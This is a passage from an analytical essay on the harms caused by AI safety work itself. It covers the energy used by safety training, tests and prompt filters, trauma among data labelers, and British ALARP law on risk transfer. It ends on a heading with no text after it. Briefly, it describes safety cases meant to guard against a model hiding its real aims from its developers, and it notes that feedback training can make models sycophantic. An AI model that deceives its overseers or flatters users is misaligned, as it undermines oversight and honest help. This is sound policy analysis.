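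It is easier to put an upper limit on the energy used in testing. Fowler and colleagues' full set of tasks took between 24 and 1,800 kWh, depending on the model. Running a hundred safety tests of that size on the most energy-intensive model would use 180,000 kWh, about 1.5% of the energy that went into Olmo 3. Human red-teaming uses far less. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat one of its filters, which at 0.24 watt-hours each comes to about 48 kWh. Even if each attempt used a hundred times as much, the total would be under 5,000 kWh.

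But safety tests are growing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that proper tests of models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive because they need more and more computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a general testing project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or just under $2 a run. A single pass through one benchmark can cost $2,829. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running a well-known coding benchmark had stayed about constant, though for some models it had risen to thousands of dollars.

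Prices are also an unreliable guide to energy use. In Fowler and colleagues' comparison, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a sixth as much per task as Kimi K3 but used between a quarter and a half as much energy, depending on the version. An assessor therefore can't use a testing budget in dollars to work out how much carbon the tests emitted.

### Filters that run on every query

Training happens once for each model, whereas a filter uses energy every time somebody sends a prompt. Anthropic calls its filters against dangerous requests constitutional classifiers, because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased the computing needed to run its models by 23.7%. In a separate Anthropic test, using a small model to screen prompts for a larger one added about 25%.

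An intermediate design checked the user's message and the model's answer together, which raised computing by 50%. It is unclear from Anthropic's summary whether this means 50% of the main model's computing or 50% more than the first filter needed. The current version adds about 1%. It first runs a check that takes very little computing, using calculations the main model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on this version, reports a 40-fold reduction from the intermediate design, which is consistent with about 1% on either reading.

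The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same filter could add a higher percentage to the computing of a smaller model, because that model uses less to begin with.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that, for some launches, up to 16% of the company's total computing went to a model that reasons about whether content breaks its safety rules. That adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else, not far below the figure for Anthropic's first filter. The 16% is a peak, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter rules and more checking, and adjusts them later. Like Anthropic, OpenAI saves computing by using small filters to select which content the larger model checks.

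The number of prompts after which a filter has used more energy than safety training is the training energy divided by the filter's extra energy per prompt. Olmo 3's safety training is assumed to have used 220,000 kWh. In a service that answers a billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each, a filter that adds 23.7% to the energy per prompt uses 0.057 watt-hours per prompt and would pass that total after about 3.9 billion prompts, or four days. A filter that adds 1% would take 92 billion prompts, or three months.

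The result depends on how much energy safety training takes. If it took a hundred times as much, as it might at a company with much larger models, the more energy-intensive filter would need just over a year to use more energy than the training did. The 1% filter would need 25 years, by which time the company would have replaced the model many times. A filter's energy use can exceed that of training very quickly, but an efficient filter's may never do so.

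Over a year, the same service would use about 88 million kWh to answer its users. The 23.7% filter would add 21 million kWh, and the 1% filter would add 0.9 million. Switching from the first filter to the second would save more energy each year than the whole development of Olmo 3 used.

An assessment limited to process harm would include the 220,000 kWh used for training in this example but omit the energy used to run the filter, up to 21 million kWh a year. It could also mislead a developer choosing between designs, because extra training that made a filter use less energy when running would appear only as additional harm.

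### An estimate of safety's share

These parts, together with a split of computing between research and serving users, give a rough range for the share of a large developer's computing that goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025. The table applies that split to figures from several organizations, so it does not describe any actual company.

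| Quantity | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing used after pretraining | 21% | 21% | Measured in GPU hours for Olmo 3 |
| Part of that computing that serves safety | 5% | 25% | Not published; assumed here |
| Safety tests as a share of research computing | 0.1% | 1.5% | Not published; estimated from benchmark runs |
| Filters as a share of computing for users | 1% | 19% | Calculated from Anthropic's reported overheads |
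| Research as a share of all computing | 50% | 50% | Estimated for OpenAI |
| Safety as a share of all computing | about 1% | about 13% | Calculated from the rows above |

At the high end, filters contribute nearly three quarters of the total. A developer that uses an efficient filter on all its traffic is therefore probably nearer the bottom of the range, at around 1% to 4%. For such a developer, the assumed 5–25% matters most. Outsiders have less evidence about this figure than about any other, but a company could narrow it by recording the purpose of each training run and test.

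Even a small share of a large AI developer's electricity use can produce substantial emissions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s, the type of GPU that trained Olmo 3, at the end of 2025. If each ran all year and drew 1.25 kW, they would use about 19 billion kWh. On the Texas grid, 1% of that would emit roughly 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 13% would emit about 800,000. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so both emissions figures may be too high, but the lower one is still about 15 times the carbon footprint of developing Olmo 3.

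## What AI safety cases include and leave out

A typical safety case for an advanced AI model would not include how many labelers had fallen ill or how much carbon the safety work had emitted, even if the developer knew both figures exactly. The omission follows from the top claim, the statement that everything else in the case has to support.

### The top claim

In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk "in the deployment context". Safety engineers support a claim like this by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm, and showing that each is under control. In this sketch, the only possible source is the deployed system. The sketch then uses an inability argument. The developer consults experts on red lines, the capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and tests the model to show that it falls short of each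 one. A labeler's trauma cannot be a hazard in this argument because no capability of the model caused it. The electricity for training cannot be one either, because the developer has already used it before deployment.

The case mentions computing only in its description of the system. The sketch says pretraining used 10^26 operations, a number the developer has to state but does not have to defend. On chips like those that trained Olmo 3, each running at about 400 trillion operations a second, that would take about 69 million GPU hours and 87 million kWh, about seven times the energy used to develop Olmo 3.

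A second barrier to including carbon emissions and harms to labelers is that both are too small. Buhl and colleagues consider only catastrophic risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Carbon emissions cause damage of this kind, but far too little to qualify. The highest estimate above for safety work at a company of OpenAI's size was about 800,000 tonnes a year. At $200 a tonne, close to the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, the damage would be $160 million a year, less than 0.2% of $100 billion.

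The same method could produce a different result. If the top claim were that neither developing nor using the system causes unacceptable harm, labeling would count as a hazard. The developer would then have to show that labelers knew what they would be reading, that nobody exceeded a daily limit, and that clinicians caught illness early, with shift records and health checks as evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case can inform the decision to begin a training run, and that it is good practice to build the case throughout development. They focus on catastrophic risks because companies' existing safety policies do.

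### Company frameworks and the EU code

METR is a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published by December of that year. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere and NVIDIA went furthest beyond catastrophic risks by including unlawful discrimination, and Cohere also listed insecure computer code. None of the 12 companies listed the energy that models consume or harm to the people who build and test them.

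Assessing models earlier would not make the frameworks cover harms to labelers. Eight of the frameworks already set conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest capability threshold. These companies accept that an unfinished model can be dangerous, but they are guarding against what the model might do, or what a thief might do with it.

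Lawmakers have taken the same approach. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, developers that sign the code must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other measures. The code gives special attention to four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the Act, a "systemic risk" must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, which excludes harm from labeling or electricity use. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to explain how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

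General risk standards consider a wider range of people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard for AI risk management, counts suppliers and affected communities among a system's stakeholders. In its example of self-driving cars, another standard, IEEE 7010, lists taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people to consider. The paper's examples from that standard do not include the workers who label street images. The paper lists how to draw boundaries in complex supply chains as an open problem, because developers have no standard way to record what a system depends on or who is responsible for each part. A developer that wanted to include its labelers would have to decide where to draw the boundary itself.

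### Evidence from the whole life of a system

Some specialists in traditional safety engineering think frontier AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most published proposals justify a model only once it is finished, by showing that it passed its tests. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They want AI safety cases to draw on evidence from a system's whole life, from the choice of training data to retirement.

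This would bring the labeling period into the safety case, and some of what Feakins and colleagues write suggests that the case could include the labelers too. They define a hazard as any potential source of harm and note that safety engineers increasingly consider psychological harm. One of their examples is protective equipment for nuclear plant workers who have to handle a dangerous chemical. A labeler who has to read descriptions of abuse is in a similar position.

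The worked argument by Feakins and colleagues does not go that far. Its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two dangers: that the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and that it hides its real aims from its developers. The argument includes training on human feedback as a way to reduce the first danger. Feakins and colleagues note that this training can also make a model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and that whoever is responsible for the risk may decide to accept this. They therefore count a safety measure's side effect on the model's behavior, but not the strain on the people who gave the feedback.

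Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count, and whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. The same questions apply to labeling. Currently the developer usually decides, and it has an obvious interest in leaving out harms it might have to pay for.

### A test of whether anyone could reasonably object

The most developed alternative is PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"), an argument pattern that Porter and colleagues proposed in 2022. Its top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". They take this standard from social contract theory. A single objection does not show that the claim is false, because someone might object for a bad reason.

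An assessor using PRAISE first identifies everyone affected and fills in three tables. These record what each group gains, the risks that remain for it after precautions, and the limits on its ability to make its own choices. The assessor has to show that the benefits are real, that the harms are justified and that the limits on choice are not excessive. For the justice argument, the assessor then considers all three tables together to judge whether the overall distribution is fair. The table below applies PRAISE's steps to labelers like those who worked on OpenAI's filter.

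| Step | What the assessor has to show | Result for the labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without benefit | No group bears only risk | Passes, because the labelers received wages |
| Risk with little benefit | Groups that gain very little receive compensation | Depends on whether $1.32 to $2 an hour counts as very little, and on whether anyone pays for treatment |
| Freedom to choose | Nobody's autonomy is unduly restricted | Fails if nobody told the workers what they would read, or if they could not refuse it |
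| Existing inequality | The system does not entrench it | Doubtful if poorly paid workers bear the harm and people in richer countries get most of the benefit |
| Agreement | Specialists and affected groups, or their representatives, accept the distribution after any adjustments | Requires labelers or their union to take part |

The first three steps remove what Porter and colleagues call problematic role combinations. If the developer cannot remove them by changing the system or its setting, or by compensating people, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deployment would be unethical. In the last step, the participants move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful participants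 from dominating.

PRAISE is a real advance for labelers because it includes them in the argument and gives them a reason to take part in the discussion. But its first step is weak, because almost anyone gets some benefit from a paid job, even if their employer exploits them, so wages alone are enough to pass. Most of the protection has to come from the later steps, which depend on judgments about what counts as a small benefit or an undue restriction.

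Carbon emissions from training create the opposite problem, because they harm people around the world, including many who will never benefit from the system. If the assessor counts these people as an affected group, they bear risk without benefit, and every system trained using fossil fuels fails at the first step unless somebody compensates them. If the assessor leaves them out, the emissions have no effect on the result. The result therefore depends more on whom the assessor counts than on any of the later reasoning.

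PRAISE does not specify how far upstream an assessment should go. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with a driverless taxi service and include development workers among those who might gain or suffer. They also name exploitation in the supply chain and the energy needed for training as possible harms. They expect assessors to work with stakeholders to find a complete list of hazards and groups, but an assessor has to decide who the stakeholders are before consulting them. Two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same filter if one included the labeling work in the analysis and the other did not.

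One defensible rule is that a safety case should count the harms within the developer's influence. OpenAI could have set a daily limit on disturbing text in its contract with Sama and sent someone to check. It had much less control over the mines that supplied the metals in its chips. This rule would count harms to labelers and red-teamers and harms from the choice of data center, and leave most mining to other assessments. But a developer could try to escape responsibility by buying finished labels from a supplier and asking no questions, so the rule would also have to cover influence the developer could have had.

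### Safety at the expense of other values

Habli and colleagues use PRAISE, an ethics argument, as the top layer of a larger design called the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. Below it are separate arguments for the safety of the whole system and of each AI model in it. Habli and colleagues criticize frontier safety cases for studying a model's capabilities in isolation from the setting where people will use it.

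The "balanced" part comes close to a rule about process harm. Habli and colleagues want developers to ensure that safety is "not unjustifiably achieved at the expense of other ethical values", such as fairness and human autonomy. A filter that protects millions of users but whose development injures a few dozen underpaid workers raises an obvious question of fairness. The word "unjustifiably" allows developers to argue that the benefit was worth the harm, so the rule requires them to justify the harm but does not forbid it.

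The rule fits the injury itself less well, because a labeler's health is another person's safety rather than a separate value. A developer that checked only fairness, privacy and autonomy could overlook the injury. However, the ethics layer includes a general duty to avoid unjustified harm, which would cover labelers if the assessor counted them among the people affected.

Safety engineers readily count the harms a safety system may cause once it is running, as one of the paper's examples shows. A satellite uses AI to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services. The engineers list two hazards: the satellite may miss a fire, or it may raise a false alarm that draws crews away from a real one. They require it to detect 95% of active fires and to raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. They could include false alarms without extending the idea of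 safety. By contrast, Habli and colleagues discuss the supply chain mainly under transparency, where a developer might explain how it chose its training data and made it accurate and balanced. That explanation can show whether the data is good enough for the system to work, but it doesn't cover the health of the people who prepared the data.

### Which kinds of harm count as safety

Another way to expand a safety case is to keep the claim about safety and widen the definition of harm. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose adding psychological harm to the physical harm that safety engineers have traditionally considered. Their threshold for harm is low enough to include temporary distress as well as mental illness, but they consider a system unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable. They cite as a precedent Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines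 harm as physical or psychological.

A labeler's PTSD clearly fits this definition of harm. Whether it counts still depends on whose harm the assessor considers, and Fearnley and colleagues are mostly concerned with users. They discuss chatbots that abuse people or encourage eating disorders. The workers they mention use AI in their jobs. In one study they cite, Kaas and colleagues examined Dora, an AI assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. They warned that clinicians could burn out faster if Dora handled the easy cases and left them only the difficult ones. Labelers and red-teamers face the same kind of risk earlier, while an AI system is being developed.

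Fearnley and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in risk assessment. The unwanted event, in this case a chatbot producing toxic content, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and measures to prevent or limit harm in between. One of the preventive measures they suggest is more adversarial testing, which would mean more red-teamers spending time eliciting and reading toxic content. A second bow tie would address this with the testers' exposure in the middle, limits on hours and a choice of topics on the left, and prompt treatment on the right.

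Even the older definition of harm covers carbon emissions. Fearnley and colleagues report that safety engineers in transport and energy now treat environmental damage as a physical harm. In both cases, then, harms are left out more because of where the assessment's boundary is drawn than because of how harm is defined.

### The case for a narrow scope

Fearnley and colleagues also make a strong argument against extending safety as far as systemic harms, which damage whole communities or institutions, such as the erosion of democracy. Safety engineers identify a risk, analyze its likelihood and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. But systemic harms develop slowly and have many political and economic causes, and tests of a model may not reveal them. Including them could overload the discipline and make "safety" mean little more than "good".

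Suppose a safety case rests on one claim, and a reviewer is 95% confident that it is true. The developer then adds four more claims, about wages, carbon, water and fairness, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer can be only 77% confident that all five are true. When such a case fails, the failure alone no longer shows whether the system is dangerous. A regulator might block a safe system because of its electricity supplier or, more worryingly, get used to approving cases that have failed.

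Counting these harms would also add to the work of writing and reviewing a safety case. Buhl and colleagues accept that even narrow safety cases take substantial resources, and they list the capacity to review them properly as an unsolved problem. A reviewer with expertise in biological weapons may know nothing about labor conditions in Nairobi, and learning about them would take time away from checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

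These objections apply to some process harms more than others. Wages are easy to check but hard to judge, since people disagree about what is fair, and fairness doesn't affect whether a filter works. Carbon emissions can be measured roughly, but there is no natural limit for a single system because the damage depends on global emissions. An injury to a labeler, by contrast, has a plausible mechanism, happens to an identifiable person and can be diagnosed with established methods. It resembles the injuries that safety engineers already deal with far more than it resembles the erosion of democracy.

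A claim about labelers' working conditions may even be easier to test than the claims that safety cases now contain. An auditor can check work records to see whether any labeler read violent text for more than two hours a day. Buhl and colleagues' sketch, by contrast, sets a yearly limit of one in ten million on the chance of a catastrophe. Confirming that limit from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, added up across all comparable systems, so developers have to rely on indirect arguments.

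A developer could solve part of the problem by arguing separately that the system is safe to use and that producing it did not cause unacceptable injury, with different reviewers for each argument. Failure of the second argument would then not wrongly imply that the system is unsafe to use. Somebody would still have to decide whether that failure should stop deployment. The extra work would also remain, but specialists in workplace health could do it.

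A defender of the narrow scope can reply that such specialists already exist. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares a broad definition of AI safety to making America's workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. The comparison supports dividing the work among institutions, but not excluding a labeler's illness from safety, because that agency's job is to prevent injuries at work. How well the division works also depends on the institutions that handle the harms safety cases leave out.

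### What other institutions do about energy

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing they used if they don't know it. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but need not publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act sets no limit on energy use, and it does not require developers to document water use or give a separate figure for safety work. Regulators can therefore learn roughly how much energy a model used, but they cannot tell whether its safety training was wasteful.

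In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI risk management framework. It recommends that organizations assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing their models.

General climate policy can do more than either of these. In the EU, a cap on power station emissions already covers most of the grid electricity that a data center uses, whatever it uses the electricity for. An EU safety case that also penalized those emissions would partly count them twice. Texas, which supplied the electricity for Olmo 3, has no such cap. So the argument that other institutions deal with carbon is fairly good in some places and poor in others, and a developer can choose where to train.

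Few governments have filled the gap with rules written for AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed government policy in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. Only 36 had a framework that addressed AI's environmental effects, and only six of those frameworks had legal force. Very few governments required anyone to disclose AI's energy or water use.

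Some existing rules are modest. Adams and colleagues single out Vietnam for its precise requirements, under which a new data center must use less than 1.4 times the electricity its computing equipment uses. The researchers who measured Olmo 3 used a multiplier of 1.2, so its data center would pass easily. This kind of standard discourages inefficient buildings but has no effect on how much computing a developer does inside them.

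### What other institutions do about labor

Labor protection has a similar gap between rules and practice. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on labor and AI in 39 of the 135 countries, 15 more than in their first edition. They found evidence of implementation in about 18 of the 39 (46%). By comparison, 72 countries had frameworks for teaching workers new skills. Training is popular with both employers and workers, while labor protection imposes costs on somebody.

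Most of these frameworks also protect people whose employers use AI to hire or manage them. Thirty-five address discrimination when AI is used in hiring, promotion, dismissal or management, and 34 require some openness about AI in management. These rules do little for people who read abusive text so that a model can learn from it. Adams and colleagues mention low pay, traumatic material and poor mental health support among data labelers and content moderators, and recommend bringing data work into AI governance. Only Mexico, Singapore, Uruguay and Chile addressed the right to organize and bargain collectively over changes that AI brings to work, and their rules were specific to platform workers.

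The index covers only policies that deal with AI, so it misses some of what protects labelers. Ordinary employment law applies to a labeling office whether or not it mentions AI, and the moderators in Kenya used it to sue Meta and Sama. But a court can usually act only after the damage is done. The ruling for 187 former moderators came about three years after the main group went to court, long after the moderators had lost their jobs.

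Supply-chain law could work earlier. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, which could include a labeling contractor in Kenya. An amendment agreed in December 2025 weakened the directive. It raised the thresholds for EU companies from 1,000 employees and a turnover of €450 million to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover within it exceeds €1.5 billion. The amendment also removed a duty to adopt climate transition plans and a common EU rule on civil liability. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029.

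The directive should still cover the largest technology companies, but an AI developer with a valuable model and 2,000 employees can fall outside it, no matter how many labelers its contractors employ. A general duty to look for abuses also sets no safe limit on the hours a person spends reading about the rape of children, so a company could carry out its checks in good faith and still have no standard for judging what it finds.

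The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has been drafting an international standard for people who find work through digital platforms. In June 2025 its member governments, employers and unions decided that the standard should include a convention, which binds only countries that ratify it, and they put the final text on the agenda for June 2026. The draft covers online work as well as jobs such as delivery, so it could help people who label data at home through a website. It would probably not have covered Sama's labelers, who were employees in an office.

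The claim that somebody else handles the problem is therefore weak for labelers. It is strongest where an ordinary labor inspector has the power to enter the office and understands psychological injury, and weakest where a developer in one country buys labels from a contractor in another, as is common in this industry. Adams and colleagues found that when a framework covered a policy area, it used a binding instrument in 58% of cases in developed economies and 22% in developing ones.

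Safety engineers already have a way to rely on another institution's work. In the notation that PRAISE and BIG use, an "away goal" is a claim that one argument depends on and a different argument supports. A safety case for a filter could include an away goal that the labeling stayed within a stated exposure limit, supported by an independent inspection. Reviewers of the safety case would only have to check that a competent inspector had done the work and found no breach, without diagnosing anyone or weighing trauma against the benefit to users. If no inspector existed, the developer would have to leave the claim unsupported or pay for an inspection itself.

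## How industrial safety rules count the risks a safety measure creates

British operators of chemical plants and nuclear sites already have to count some of the harm their safety measures cause. The law requires them to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and their regulators expect a safety case to show that they have. Deciding what is reasonably practicable means weighing a measure's benefit against what it takes to provide it, so courts and regulators have had to decide whose risks and costs to include.

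### A test from the coal mines

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an underground road gave way and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by a legal advice charity, an owner could avoid liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The court's test weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An owner could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two.

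The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same idea to employers throughout Great Britain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains it with two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. Between these extremes, the presumption is that the employer should take the precaution. Under ALARP, an employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

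HSE's draft *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) expresses this as a formula. An employer may reject a measure if its cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor. In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. At £1.25 million per death, £140,000 per serious injury and £11,000 per slight one, the harm comes to £32.8 million. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £82,000.

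The law does not set the factor. HSE inspectors use at least 1 or 2 where the risk is already low, and at least 10 where it is barely tolerable. They treat the calculation as one part of a judgment, and an employer cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk.

### Moving risk from one group to another

A safety measure may lower the risk for some people by raising it for others, which is called risk transfer. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, says the employer should offset the added risk against the measure's benefit, but only as far as the employer controls that risk.

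HSE gives the example of a company that stores a hazardous chemical in bulk. Switching to drums would let it keep less of the chemical on site, which would make the neighbors safer. But its operators would have to change the drums, and each changeover could expose them to the chemical. The company must consider this added risk when it decides whether to switch.

HSE gives no figures for the drums, so suppose that they would cost £500,000 to install and that the disproportion factor is 10. Over the life of the plant, they would prevent harm to neighbors valued at £100,000 and cause harm to operators valued at £60,000. If the company ignored the harm to operators, the benefit would justify spending up to £1 million, and it would have to install the drums. The table shows three ways of counting the harm to operators.

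| Treatment of the harm to operators | Calculation | Most the company must spend | Must it install the drums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract it from the benefit, then apply the factor | 10 × (£100,000 − £60,000) | £400,000 | No |
| Apply a factor of 10 to neighbors and 3 to operators | 10 × £100,000 − 3 × £60,000 | £820,000 | Yes |
| Add it to the cost of the measure | 10 × £100,000 − £60,000 | £940,000 | Yes |

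HSE's rule matches the first row. A pound of harm to an operator cancels a pound of benefit to a neighbor, so the two groups count equally. Adding the harm to the cost would give a neighbor's safety ten times the weight of an operator's. A developer would make the same mistake if it counted labelers' injuries as a cost of a filter, like electricity, and multiplied the benefit to users by a factor.

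The second row reflects a complication in HSE's practice. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public. Its guidance on risk transfer does not explain how to combine these factors when a measure moves risk from one group to the other. In this example, how they are combined determines whether the company has to install the drums.

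Operators also have protection that does not depend on this calculation. HSE inspectors check that risks to workers and risks to everyone else are each ALARP. A company that installs drums must still consider better handling equipment or protective clothing for its operators, even if the drums prevent far more harm than they cause. The equivalent rule for a filter would combine a net test with a duty to each group. Showing that users gained more than labelers lost would not be enough if shorter shifts could have prevented some of the trauma at a reasonable cost.

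The British government is reconsidering gross disproportion in the nuclear industry. In November 2025 an independent review, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommended reforms across the regulatory system. One would replace the test of whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate with a test of whether the measure is proportionate, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed essentially the same test. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. The target for completing the reforms is the end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*.

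If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1, subtracting the £60,000 harm to operators from the benefit would give the same answer as adding it to the cost. The drums would also fail the test easily, because their net benefit is only £40,000. A lower factor makes it simpler to count the harm a measure causes, but it also lets employers refuse more measures because of their cost.

### What a nuclear operator has to consider

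ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, explains in more detail what to weigh. An operator should consider the whole site, the short and long term, and every group exposed, including different groups of workers. It should also ask whether a safety measure creates new risks, for instance by activating when nothing is wrong. A measure that protects the public from radiation but exposes maintenance staff to more of it would therefore need a justification that covers both effects.

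Some safety work temporarily raises risk. Dismantling an old nuclear plant can put workers in more danger than leaving it alone for another year, but it removes a hazard that would otherwise remain for future generations. ONR accepts such increases if the operator monitors and controls them, and it expects the operator to compare them with the risk of doing nothing. It does not generally accept that an increase is justified simply because it is short.

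Labeling for a filter similarly exposes labelers for a few months, and the filter then protects users for years. Under ONR's position, a developer could not dismiss that exposure just because the contract was brief. Labelers' symptoms can also continue long after they stop reading, which is a further reason for caution.

In this balance, an operator has to assess only risks that it can reasonably foresee and that are within its control or influence. For example, if an accident at one nuclear site could harm people at the site next door, the first site's operator cannot include the second site's spending on protection in its own ALARP justification unless the same company owns both. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which sets out agreed principles for the industry, confirms that only the risk and sacrifice associated with the operator's own business count.

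ONR itself can consider somewhat wider effects, such as those on another operator's site, when it decides whether to grant permission or take enforcement action. But it believes it has no authority to consider the need to cut carbon emissions or maintain the electricity supply. Nuclear operators control their environmental effects mainly under a separate duty to use the "best available techniques", which does allow for wider social, economic and environmental factors. A filter's carbon emissions would therefore fit poorly into an ALARP assessment, even one that included its labelers.

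Separate rules cover the people who build a nuclear site's safety equipment. ONR's *Construction (Design and Management)* (2024) explains the 2015 regulations for construction projects, which apply from the first design to demolition. Designers must remove risks to builders where reasonably practicable. The client must appoint people with suitable skills and experience and make arrangements for managing health and safety. It keeps its legal duties even when it hires a principal contractor to run the site. A plant designed abroad must comply if the client wants to build it in Great Britain.

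The construction rules show that separate limits can apply while the important decisions are still being made. An engineer designing a flood wall has to consider the risks to the people who will build it before the drawings are final. Under a similar rule for labeling, a developer would have to consider labelers' exposure before choosing which passages to send them. If its selection method concentrated harmful passages, as OpenAI's did, the developer would have to justify how many it sent and look for ways to send fewer, such as removing near-duplicates.

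### Whether buying labels means controlling the work

HSE's limit on risk transfer could exclude most labelers, because developers often buy labeling from contractors. An earlier version of the guidance, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2003), illustrates the problem using the example of a company that keeps less of a chemical on site by having road tankers deliver it as needed. People along the route then bear some of the risk that the site's neighbors used to bear. The company can choose the delivery schedule, but it cannot control the rest of the traffic and may not employ the driver.

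British judges have disagreed about how much control an employer needs before it is responsible for a contractor's work. In *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester* (1994), the High Court held that the employer had to exercise some control over the contractor or have a duty to do so. Being able to control the contractor was not enough, and an employer that left the contractor to work as it saw fit was not responsible for the work. Under this approach, a developer would benefit from not asking about its labelers.

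The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a different approach two years later. Associated Octel had hired a small firm to repair the lining of a tank at its chemical plant. A worker from the firm was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapor, badly burning him. Octel argued that it had no right to control how its contractors worked, but the court rejected this defense, according to The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996). Lord Hoffmann held that repairing the tank was part of running a chemical plant, so Octel had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions would make the repair safe.

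On this reasoning, a developer's responsibility would depend on whether labeling was part of its business. OpenAI was much like Octel repairing its own tank when it commissioned labels to build a filter for its own products. A developer that bought a ready-made set of labels, which the supplier had already sold to others, would be more like a company buying a replacement tank. Even for commissioned work, the comparison is limited because the injured man was working at Octel's plant, whereas Sama's employees were in an office in Nairobi, where the British Act does not apply.

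A developer might be responsible even under the narrower test from 1994, because it may have a great deal of control over the material workers read while having little over their counseling and shifts. OpenAI chose the hazardous passages it sent to Sama, and it could have sent fewer without managing Sama's office.

Octel also had a system that should have prevented the accident. Contractors had to describe each job and get permission from Octel's engineers, who were supposed to decide what precautions it needed. The prosecution produced evidence that the engineers applied this system perfunctorily. Octel had given the worker protective clothing and a mask, but not a closed container for the acetone, a safe lamp or forced ventilation. A labeling contract that limits exposure and promises counseling could have the same weakness if nobody at the developer checks that labelers get these protections.

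### Cleanup work that can cost more life than it saves

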